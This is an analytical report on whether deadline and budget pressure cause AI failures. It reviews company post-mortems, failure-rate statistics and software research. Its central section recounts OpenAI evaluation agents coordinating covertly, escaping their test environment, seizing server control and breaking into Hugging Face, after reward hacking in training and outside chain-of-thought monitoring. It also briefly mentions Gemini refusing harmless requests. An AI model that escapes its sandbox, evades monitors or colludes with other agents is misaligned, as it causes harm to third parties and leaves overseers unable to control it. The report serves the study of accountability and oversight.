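Some of the clearest written evidence of competitive pressure dates from October 2025, after OpenAI had moved users to the less flattering GPT-5. That month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to employees who had access to the message. An attached memo included the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Turley had overseen the April update, but the October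 message is not evidence of what he or anyone else was thinking in April.

### How Google and xAI explained their failures

Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse Nazis. In February 2024, a Google senior vice president explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that engineers had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and promised "extensive testing" before restoring the feature. Raghavan did not say what testing Google had done before the launch three weeks earlier.

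Google's engineers tuned the image generator because early prototypes had produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarised an investigation by Wired magazine. The correction went too far in the other direction. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes*.

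Google's co-founder Sergey Brin publicly admitted to rushing out the image generator without proper testing, according to Benzinga. Wired interviewed more than 50 current and former employees and learned that Google had given a team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, Quartz reported. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the project, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". That project produced the original chatbot, so it is only background to the later decision to release the image tool.

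In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update from the night of 7 July that had accidentally restored some retired instructions. Engineers ran experiments and found three of these instructions responsible: to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. As a result, Grok responded to hateful threads with more hateful posts. Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about three that afternoon.

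xAI's account was precise about the wording of the instructions. In the passages that Engadget quoted, however, the company did not explain how retired instructions had got into a working product, or whether anyone had tested the update. It also left out a recent decision of its own. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. That new instruction closely resembles one of the retired lines, so it may have contributed, and blaming the retired lines made the failure look more like an accident. There is no published evidence that staff at xAI had doubts beforehand, or that they were working to a deadline.

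None of the three companies named a source of pressure, and only OpenAI described an organisational cause.

| | OpenAI: GPT-4o update | Google: Gemini images | xAI: Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical cause | Combined training changes weakened the signal that restrained flattery | Tuning for variety applied where it made no sense; the model became too cautious | An update restored retired instructions |
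| Organisational cause | No launch test for sycophancy; user data outweighed testers' doubts | None given | None given |
| Source of pressure | None given | None given | None given |
| Left out | Who approved the launch; the importance of return visits | What testing came before the launch; who approved it | How the instructions returned; who checked the update; the new instruction of early July |

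Some of the gaps in the companies' explanations may come from how quickly they were written. xAI published its statement three days after the Grok incident, and OpenAI took a week. In that time, engineers can find a faulty instruction by removing lines and watching what changes. But to learn why nobody had tested the update, someone has to interview the people who approved it, who may also be the ones signing off on the explanation.

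## What did OpenAI miss before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had explained its faulty GPT-4o update within a week, but this post-mortem took five weeks. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives much more detail about what employees knew and when. They had come across parts of the problem three times before the break-in, but none of these discoveries led to a lasting halt.

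### Forty-six days

Around 26 May, about a month and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face began, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving notes for one another on it. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when the rules did not allow it. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whether the team told anyone else.

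On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. The agents broke into Hugging Face 14 days later.

Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal server the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had knocked the server out late on 4 July. Security staff opened an incident, took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet by a different route, and the break-in ran from 11 to 13 July.

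| Date | What staff had found | What OpenAI did | Days until the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | No action made public | 46 |
| 27 June | An evaluation was behind the scanning of the network | Let the run continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of a shared server | Opened a security incident and took the server offline | 6 |
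| 7 July | No further problem reported | Resumed evaluations | 4 |

The 46 days consist of 32 before the alert, eight between the alert and the security incident, two while OpenAI made repairs, and four after the restart. Stopping one run on 27 June would not have prevented the July runs unless somebody had also asked what the agents were doing. But if somebody had looked more closely that day, they might have found the administrator access eight days sooner.

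The May sighting may have mattered more than the count suggests, because reacting to it might have given OpenAI a different model as well as a safer test environment. The research model that later led the break-in trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day as the technical report, OpenAI describes a training run that rewarded increasingly complex cheating and accepts that this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

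OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It learned of its own role only because a separate alert went off on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI shut down the last running copy from that family of models on 29 July.

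### What OpenAI conceded

The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know that the message board existed or grasp the significance of agents communicating with one another. Another team had seen the board in May. More surprisingly, responders had also described a message board while investigating the alert of 27 June, eight days before the security incident. People handling an alert therefore had the information, but it did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response. Barkett and colleagues would call this structural secrecy. Similarly, the officials who approved *Challenger*'s last launch did not know about the six waivers.

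This gap probably affected the restart. Resuming work once the server was repaired made sense if leaders believed they were dealing with a compromised server. Had they known that agents had been helping one another get around restrictions for weeks, they would have had reason to expect another attempt. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but only as a side effect.

OpenAI was less direct about who was responsible for responding. It wrote in the technical report that such behaviour does not always fit "neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It promised to specify which teams must respond, and to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which implies that these responsibilities had been unclear. In the shorter post, OpenAI acknowledged that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" had contributed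 to the incident.

The division between safety and security affected what people looked for. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later saw the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. Someone investigating a security problem looks for the hole and closes it, which is roughly what OpenAI did on 5 and 6 July. Investigating misalignment would also mean asking why the agents had tried to get through it.

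The third concession is that OpenAI's automatic monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the break-in. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, known as its chain of thought, and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. Before the incident, they covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most internal use of coding agents.

OpenAI had a good reason to run those evaluations without some of its usual safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. That reason does not apply to a monitor that alerts a person when something looks wrong. Such monitors use computing power, and OpenAI has since promised to spend significantly more on them, but it did not give cost as the reason for not monitoring the evaluations. By November, its monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes'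 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because engineers had used the incident to make the monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour. Even if the estimate is right, the monitors would have given the company about a day to act, whereas its employees had already had 14 days from the June alert and 46 from the first sighting. Monitors also help only if people act on their warnings, and on 27 June employees had a warning and let the run continue.

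### What OpenAI left for a separate review

The technical report covers network controls, monitoring and training at length, but OpenAI deferred the question of why its staff responded as they did. It said it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents during training and evaluation.

OpenAI judges those responses differently in its two accounts. It writes in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter post that they "should have". Only in the post, then, does OpenAI admit that it ought to have responded earlier. The post's 16-event timeline also omits the alert of 27 June, so anyone who relied on it would not learn that staff had considered stopping and decided against it.

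A blameless review normally leaves out the names of the on-call staff, but it should still explain what they knew and why their decision seemed sensible at the time. Perhaps they thought the scanning was harmless, or that stopping the run would waste expensive computing time. They may also have lacked the authority to stop it, since OpenAI wrote only that they "advised" against the need for a halt. Each possibility would call for a different remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report contained essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

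Outside researchers could not fill this gap, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period begins the day evaluations resumed, so it excludes the May sighting and the June alert.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its separate review, but it has published several related changes. In September it began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing their most advanced training runs. The proposal includes early guidelines on operating practices and on investigating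 misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. Such guidelines can improve the response to the next incident, but they don't explain the decisions of May, June and July.

### The warnings about testing

OpenAI did not mention a deadline when it described those decisions. The New York Times reported evidence of one on 29 September, in an article that Business Standard also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

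The newspaper had seen the messages containing the warning, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The article drew on accounts from employees and independent researchers to present the exchange as part of a pattern of OpenAI not prioritizing security. Some of those researchers said they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports.

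In a longer Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report and concern seriously, and had internal channels for raising them. He accepted that it needed to improve its safety work faster as its models became more capable, and said it had slowed some development. In that summary, he did not dispute the executives' answer to the two employees. Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the day-to-day security decisions.

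In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that the company had "raced ahead, anyway" and that its management should go. His explanation of the cause is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support it.

The evidence of schedule pressure is strongest for monitoring. The employees complained that OpenAI was not watching its models properly during tests, and executives reportedly gave the release schedule as their reason for pressing on. The company later admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors had not covered these evaluations. Uber's managers, by contrast, had given safety as their reason for limiting the car's braking.

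Still, the article does not establish that the employees were asking for the particular monitors that were missing in July, or identify the models they had in mind. Which models they meant is important because the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial model that OpenAI had released by the time it published its report. A hurry to release one model could have left the shared test environment poorly monitored for both, but that is an inference.

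There is even less evidence about the decisions closer to the break-in. Nobody has reported that the on-call staff on 27 June had a release date in mind, or that one influenced the restart on 7 July. Resuming work after two days looks hasty now, but a company that believed it had fixed the problem would also have done so. The emails were written months earlier, so they aren't evidence of what anyone was thinking in the week of the restart.

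NASA tests a cause by asking whether correcting it would have prevented the failure, which helps to separate these claims. Monitoring the evaluations would probably have given OpenAI a chance to stop the agents, although the June alert shows that staff might not have taken it. Schedule pressure would be a less direct cause. It is a plausible reason for the poor monitoring, but the article supports that link without proving it.

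### Was it an ordinary security failure?

OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking others without authorisation, and attributed it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". On this account, employees could not be expected to recognise the signs they saw, because nothing like it had happened before.

In November, four critics took the opposite view in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). They described a "64-day sequence of operational failures", counting from the May sighting until OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model. They called these conventional failures of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible. They argued that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk giving OpenAI a defence, because talk of rogue agents draws attention away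 from the managers who set the goals and the limits.

Parts of OpenAI's own report support them. The company wrote that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that basic precautions, such as giving each user as little access as possible, remain vital. Yet OpenAI had designed many of its research jobs to use the same login to the shared server, and agents could use that login to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

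The behaviour was new, which excuses some of the decisions better than others. In May, a note from one agent asking others for a missing file might have looked like a curiosity, and it became ominous only in light of later events. The alert of 27 June is harder to judge. Agents in this evaluation were supposed to hack, so staff may have expected signs of hacking and relaxed once they had traced the alert to the test. NASA's managers had likewise found the foam strikes less alarming once the strikes fit their experience. Outsiders would need to know how many similar alerts the staff handled that month to judge whether this one should have stood out.

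Other signs were clear without hindsight. In May, an agent reached the internet, which broke the rules whatever its reasons. By 5 July, responders had found an unauthorised account and administrator-level control of a server, which would alarm a security team whether a person or a program was responsible.

The claim that the circumstances were rare has also weakened. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, though it still considers the Hugging Face break-in the most severe. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If several developers missed the same danger, it was probably hard to see from inside any one of them. But they may also all have been testing their models under similar pressure.

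Some observers think the critics understate what was new. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, people who play it down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue "are missing the point". Even a well-run test environment may have flaws, and it matters that a model will look for them. This view is compatible with blaming the company's procedures. Mowshowitz worries a great deal about misaligned AI, yet his earlier post, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, also called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure". The agents' behaviour gave the company something to detect in May and June, and its procedures allowed that behaviour to continue.

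### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's clearest change to those procedures is a rule for responding to alerts from its new monitoring system. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff who are paged may also end the experiment themselves, which gives them something close to stop authority. OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

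*Challenger*'s engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. The rule reverses that burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence counts in favour of stopping, and work can stop before the engineer who suspects a problem understands it.

The rule would probably have required a pause on 27 June if the alert had qualified as severe, because the responders had confirmed that the alert was real. It might not have qualified, since it came from a conventional security tool and OpenAI wrote the rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. Somebody also has to decide which alerts are severe, so a team under pressure could follow the rule and still avoid a pause by giving an alert a lower rating, much as NASA's managers did with the foam loss of October 2002.

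The rule also does not cover restarts, and the last decision before the break-in was to resume work on 7 July. OpenAI promised to decide who may approve a restart, but its report does not specify what evidence that person would need.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a further safeguard, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. This would help most in a fast-moving emergency. A faster shutdown would have made no difference on 27 June, because staff traced the alert to the right evaluation and advised letting the evaluation run.

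## How often is pressure the cause, and how can anyone tell?

A royal commission could read the budget papers for Robodebt, and journalists obtained internal messages about Uber's test cars and OpenAI's agents. Few AI failures are examined by anyone with that kind of access, so the famous cases cannot show how often pressure is the cause. Larger counts come from interviews, surveys and news reports, and most do not measure how often pressure leads to failure.

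### Where the 80% figure comes from

People who write about failed AI projects often say that 80% of them fail, and many credit the figure to RAND, an American research institute. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024, researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience of building AI models. They identified five root causes:

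- People misunderstand, or fail to explain, what problem the AI is supposed to solve.
- The organisation lacks the data to train a good model.
- Teams chase the newest technology instead of solving the user's problem.
- The organisation lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and run finished models.
- The problem is too hard for AI.

Deadlines are not on the list, but many leaders were unprepared for how long it takes, and how much it costs, to get data ready. IT Pro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* reports that RAND advised leaders to commit a team to one problem for at least a year and warned that rigid cycles of short tasks suit AI work badly. RAND is criticizing impatience, which is more likely to lead to an abandoned project than to an injured user.

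The interviews show what engineers believe goes wrong. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of the interviewees were not managers, so they may have been inclined to blame leaders. An engineer can see that a leader gave up early but may not know what happened to the leader's budget.

RAND attributed the 80% figure to "some estimates" in its newsletter and did not count failed projects itself. The headline of *AI Apocalypse*, an article about the study, nevertheless credited the figure to RAND.

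The similar claim that 85% of AI projects fail is easier to trace. The consulting firm Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams. Gartner cited no data for this forecast, and a project can produce some errors and still be useful. According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, many articles nevertheless restated the forecast as a claim that 85% of projects fail to deliver. The International Institute for Analytics' *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype* criticised a white paper for doing the same, and added that nobody had ever studied even a systematic sample of AI projects to see how many fail. The 80% figure may be a rounded version of the same forecast.

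By contrast, Gartner's *70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful*, from later in 2018, reports a survey in which about 70% of 307 organisations using or piloting AI for online sales called their projects very or extremely successful.

Writers have kept changing what the numbers mean. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, wrote that RAND had attributed 80.3% of AI project failures to missing checks and audit trails, and that Gartner had linked 85% of failures to poor data. Both claims look like garbled versions of the older figures, which were a second-hand estimate and a prediction. Anyone who took the new versions at face value would think that researchers had measured the causes of failure.

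### What the surveys count

Later surveys disagree widely, partly because they define failure differently. An MIT study reported that 95% of AI pilots fail, a figure that sent technology shares sharply lower (Kahn, 2025, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*). Gartner had reported that 54% of AI projects got from pilot to production (2022, *80% of Executives Think Automation Can Be Applied to Any Business Decision*). A company can lose money on a system it puts into production, or stop a pilot because it has learned what it wanted to know, so reaching production is an imperfect measure of success.

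Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations in November and December 2025. They reported that 28% of their AI uses had fully succeeded and met financial expectations, 20% had failed outright, and about half fell in between. Of the 57% of managers who had at least one failure, many said they had expected too much, too fast. They had assumed that AI would immediately automate complex tasks or cut costs, and when it didn't, confidence fell and projects stalled. This is a kind of time pressure, but it ended the projects before they could do much damage.

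In *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, Kelly (2026) reported in October that, according to Gartner research, more than a third of AI projects had run over budget and only 3% of organisations had achieved the savings they wanted. A manager who has overspent without achieving savings has a motive to cut testing, but the figures don't show how many managers did so.

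Two other surveys from autumn 2026 come closer to measuring harm. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that 80% of executives in a survey it commissioned said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives between 14 and 24 September, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40% of the organisations with such an incident changed their AI policies in response, but notes that these were the executives' own reports and that nobody had audited the incidents.

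BSI, the British standards body, reported in October that 75% of businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and repeated the figure in *Human by Design* (2026). The figure measures the share of businesses with at least one failure, which can be high even when most AI systems work. Suppose every business runs 20 systems, and each system independently has a 6.7% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all 20 work all year is 0.933²⁰, or 25%, so 75% of businesses would report a failure even though more than nine in ten systems had worked. IBM and BSI also both sell services that help companies manage AI, so they benefit from alarming results.

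An executive who reports a failure may not know why it happened. Only 47% of the businesses in BSI's survey had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills), so many of the failures probably never had a post-mortem. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

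### Why incident databases rarely mention a deadline

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm by AI systems. In 2022 two of its researchers, Pittaras and McGregor, began to sort the incidents by cause. They explained in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that airlines and some other industries must report and analyse incidents, while AI developers had no such duty. Outsiders therefore "seldom" knew the exact causes of an AI incident.

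The method starts with what news reports usually include and infers what they usually leave out. A reader nearly always learns what the system was for, such as translation. An expert can often guess how it worked by looking at similar systems in the database, then use both its purpose and how it probably worked to infer which technical faults were likely. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, slightly more than half of the labels were "potential".

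Experts can make such guesses because translation programs resemble one another and tend to fail in similar ways, but they cannot infer from a mistranslation that the developer had cancelled a test in March. The scheme covered only technical causes, averaging 3.8 of them per incident. Pittaras and McGregor accepted that safe design also depends on organisational processes and planned to add other perspectives later.

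News reports mention organisational causes mainly when someone sues, leaks documents or resigns in protest, so most entries don't mention pressure, even if there was some. But in the few cases with inside sources, pressure may be overrepresented, because satisfied employees have less reason to talk to journalists.

Researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from the database either, because nobody knows how many systems were running without incident. It held about 330 incidents when Pittaras and McGregor did their work, and Mills reported that it had added 179 more between August and October 2026 alone. AI systems may have become more dangerous, but people were also using far more of them and journalists were paying closer attention.

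### When 80% of failures show pressure

Even a perfect set of post-mortems can make pressure look like a cause of failure when it is only common. Imagine 1,000 AI projects, 800 of them under heavy pressure from a deadline or a budget. Suppose that 4% of projects fail whether or not they are under pressure. Then 32 of the pressured projects fail, and so do eight of the others. Somebody who reads all 40 post-mortems will find pressure in 32 of them, or 80%, and may well mistake it for the main cause of failure, although 80% of all the projects were under pressure.

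Now suppose that pressure doubles the risk.

| | Pressure has no effect | Pressure doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 800 projects under pressure | 32 (4%) | 64 (8%) |
| Failures among 200 other projects | 8 (4%) | 8 (4%) |
| Share of post-mortems that show pressure | 80% | 89% |

The share of post-mortems that show pressure is only nine percentage points higher when pressure is very harmful than when it is harmless. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at projects that did not fail. If pressure has no effect, 768 of the 960 successful projects were under pressure, or 80%, the same share as among the failed projects.

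The projects in such a comparison must also be alike in other ways. Companies may set their tightest deadlines for their newest and most ambitious products, which would fail more often even with plenty of time. The sample must be large, too. With 100 projects instead of 1,000, a doubled risk would produce about six failures under pressure and one without. If pressure had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still happen more than half the time.

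Even a good comparison of failure rates would not show whether pressure caused a particular failure. If pressure doubles the risk and 64 pressured projects fail, 32 of them would have failed anyway. To identify which 32, an investigator needs evidence from inside each project.

### Judging a decision after the failure

People who look for that evidence already know the outcome. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students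 told that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38% chance, compared with 21% in the group that was not told the outcome.

All the students had read the same account, but the supposed outcome changed which details seemed important. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated that outcome as more probable than people who had not been told it, so a reviewer cannot remove the bias just by trying to ignore what happened.

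Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), using medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated this decision on a seven-point scale, sometimes after reading that the operation had succeeded and sometimes after reading that the man had died. Across the cases, they rated decisions higher when the outcome was good, although they had all the information the physician had. The students who were asked whether outcomes should count agreed that they should not.

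A manager who keeps a launch date despite an unfinished test is in much the same position as that physician. Colleagues may remember the manager as decisive and the last month as busy if the launch goes well, but may remember that month as a reckless rush if it ends in disaster.

This can distort even the comparison with successful projects. In the example of 1,000 projects, where pressure has no effect, a researcher might ask staff afterwards whether they were under pressure. If they recall it in 30 of the 32 failed projects where it existed, but in only 480 of the 768 successful ones, the researcher would count 30 failures among the 510 projects reported as under pressure (5.9%) and ten among the other 490 (2.0%). Pressure would then seem to almost triple the risk of failure.

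Somebody therefore has to record the pressure before anyone knows the outcome. Three researchers did something like this with AI projects from October 2019 to December 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*. They embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company and followed the projects as they happened. One researcher, Arvind Karunakaran, traced the trouble to very early contacts between developers and employees elsewhere in the business. A study of one company cannot show how common this is, but the researchers did not have to rely on what people remembered after a project had failed.

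### What research on time pressure has found

The evidence is better for ordinary software development, where researchers have compared hurried and unhurried work. For *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) screened 5,414 sources and kept 102 papers. They excluded papers that only brought up time pressure afterwards as a possible explanation for an unexpected result, a rule that would also exclude many claims about AI failures.

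Among the papers that used statistical tests on company records or experiments, seven found that people worked more efficiently under pressure, two found that some pressure helped but too much did harm, and two found a loss of efficiency. Nine papers reported that quality fell under pressure and three that it rose, but in two of those three the difference could easily have been chance. Kuutila and colleagues suspected that quality suffers because people spend less time on the work.

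In one experiment with 130 students, those who tested software under a time limit found fewer defects than the others but more defects per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers, working separately, could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort. A company that shortens a test may therefore still find about as many defects if it uses the saved time for a second team, but it will find fewer if it shortens the test to launch sooner.

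Not all work can go faster. In another experiment, people who wrote database queries under time pressure got fewer right and worked no faster. Many AI evaluations are probably closer to this, because computers need a certain amount of time to run them and experts need a certain amount to read the results.

Records from real projects show mixed results. In one study of companies whose developers worked at different sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. The researcher measured pressure by how many tasks people were doing at once, which also measures distraction. Another study found no significant difference in defects between projects with expedited schedules and other projects.

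Surveys and interviews suggest which safeguards teams drop first under pressure. In a survey of 226 software professionals, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing code, making it the most common answer. Interviews for another study indicated that developers under pressure work harder but also start to skip reviews, tests and documentation. In a survey-based study of eight failed projects, teams on six of them had omitted quality checks because of overambitious delivery dates. These accounts support the idea that teams drop safeguards to meet deadlines, though most of them come from people looking back.

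Engineers at a telecoms company blamed time pressure for 40% of defects. On its own, this figure has the same weakness as the 80% in the invented example, because nobody knows how much of the company's sound code was also written in a hurry. The breakdown by type of defect is more informative. The engineers blamed pressure for 70% of faults in algorithms but only 17% of missing or wrong functions. If they had been using pressure as an excuse for everything, the two shares would probably have been closer.

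Contrary to the usual story, people under time pressure in some experiments were more willing to report bad news and less willing to continue a troubled project. Deadlines may focus attention on whether a project can succeed at all. But participants in an experiment don't risk a promotion by reporting bad news, as employees might, so the results may not hold in real workplaces.

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, studied 66 company projects and found that as budget pressure rose, projects took less time and effort up to a point, then more. Schedule pressure reduced both. The study is often cited for the idea that moderate pressure helps and strong pressure harms, but that pattern held only for budget pressure. An earlier paper, Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*,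 did find a U-shaped curve for schedule pressure and project length, but Kuutila and colleagues trusted it less because it gave neither the sample size nor the statistical values.

Time and effort are also the wrong measures for safety. In the 66 projects, schedule pressure made the work faster but was correlated with more defects for the size of the program, while budget pressure was correlated with fewer defects. These correlations don't account for how complex each project was, so they don't prove that a tight budget improves software. But they suggest that a manager who watches only speed could mistake a tight schedule for a success while defects accumulate.

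This research suggests that time pressure usually lowers quality somewhat, mainly by cutting the time people spend on checking. The studies do not show how often the extra defects cause serious harm, and many of their participants were students. Few studies make this kind of comparison between AI teams.

### A post-mortem that blamed no deadline

In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic explained why its model Claude had been giving some users worse answers for several weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs:

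- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and two days later the share peaked at 16%.
- On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration that occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious mistakes in computer code.
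- In late August, new code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. Claude picks each word from a list of likely candidates, and the fault sometimes produced the wrong list.

A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the third bug. Engineers removed that safeguard just before a failure because, by their account, they wrongly thought they had fixed the underlying problem. They gave no sign of having been short of time.

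Anthropic also explained why it took weeks to find the bugs. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations" and promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on the systems customers use.

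Anthropic's account doesn't mention a deadline, but that is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because Anthropic wrote the account itself and OpenAI's post-mortem of the flattering GPT-4o update didn't mention pressure either. Still, Anthropic's explanation accounts for the delay without a deadline, since engineers with another month would have run the same evaluations and missed the same bugs.

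The post-mortem reports that the misrouted requests went to servers for an upcoming product and that engineers removed a workaround that same month. It doesn't connect these facts with haste, though a reader who expected a rushed launch could infer one from them. The only trade-off it describes is a small one about efficiency. Anthropic had used a fast, approximate method to list the likely words because it saved computing time, and after the failure it accepted a slightly slower, exact method.

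### A test for claims about pressure

An investigator who cannot compare hundreds of projects can still ask for three pieces of evidence before accepting that pressure caused a failure:

1. A document from before the failure that records the trade-off, such as a budget that counts on removing a check, or an email that turns down a test because of the launch date.
2. A safeguard that somebody dropped, shortened or never installed at that time and because of that decision.
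3. A reason to think the safeguard would have worked, such as an earlier case in which it caught the same fault, or a later trial.

The first requirement protects against hindsight, because nobody who wrote the document knew what would happen. The second excludes pressure that was merely present, as it was in the 32 failures in the invented example. The third is needed because a hurried team may drop a check that would have found nothing.

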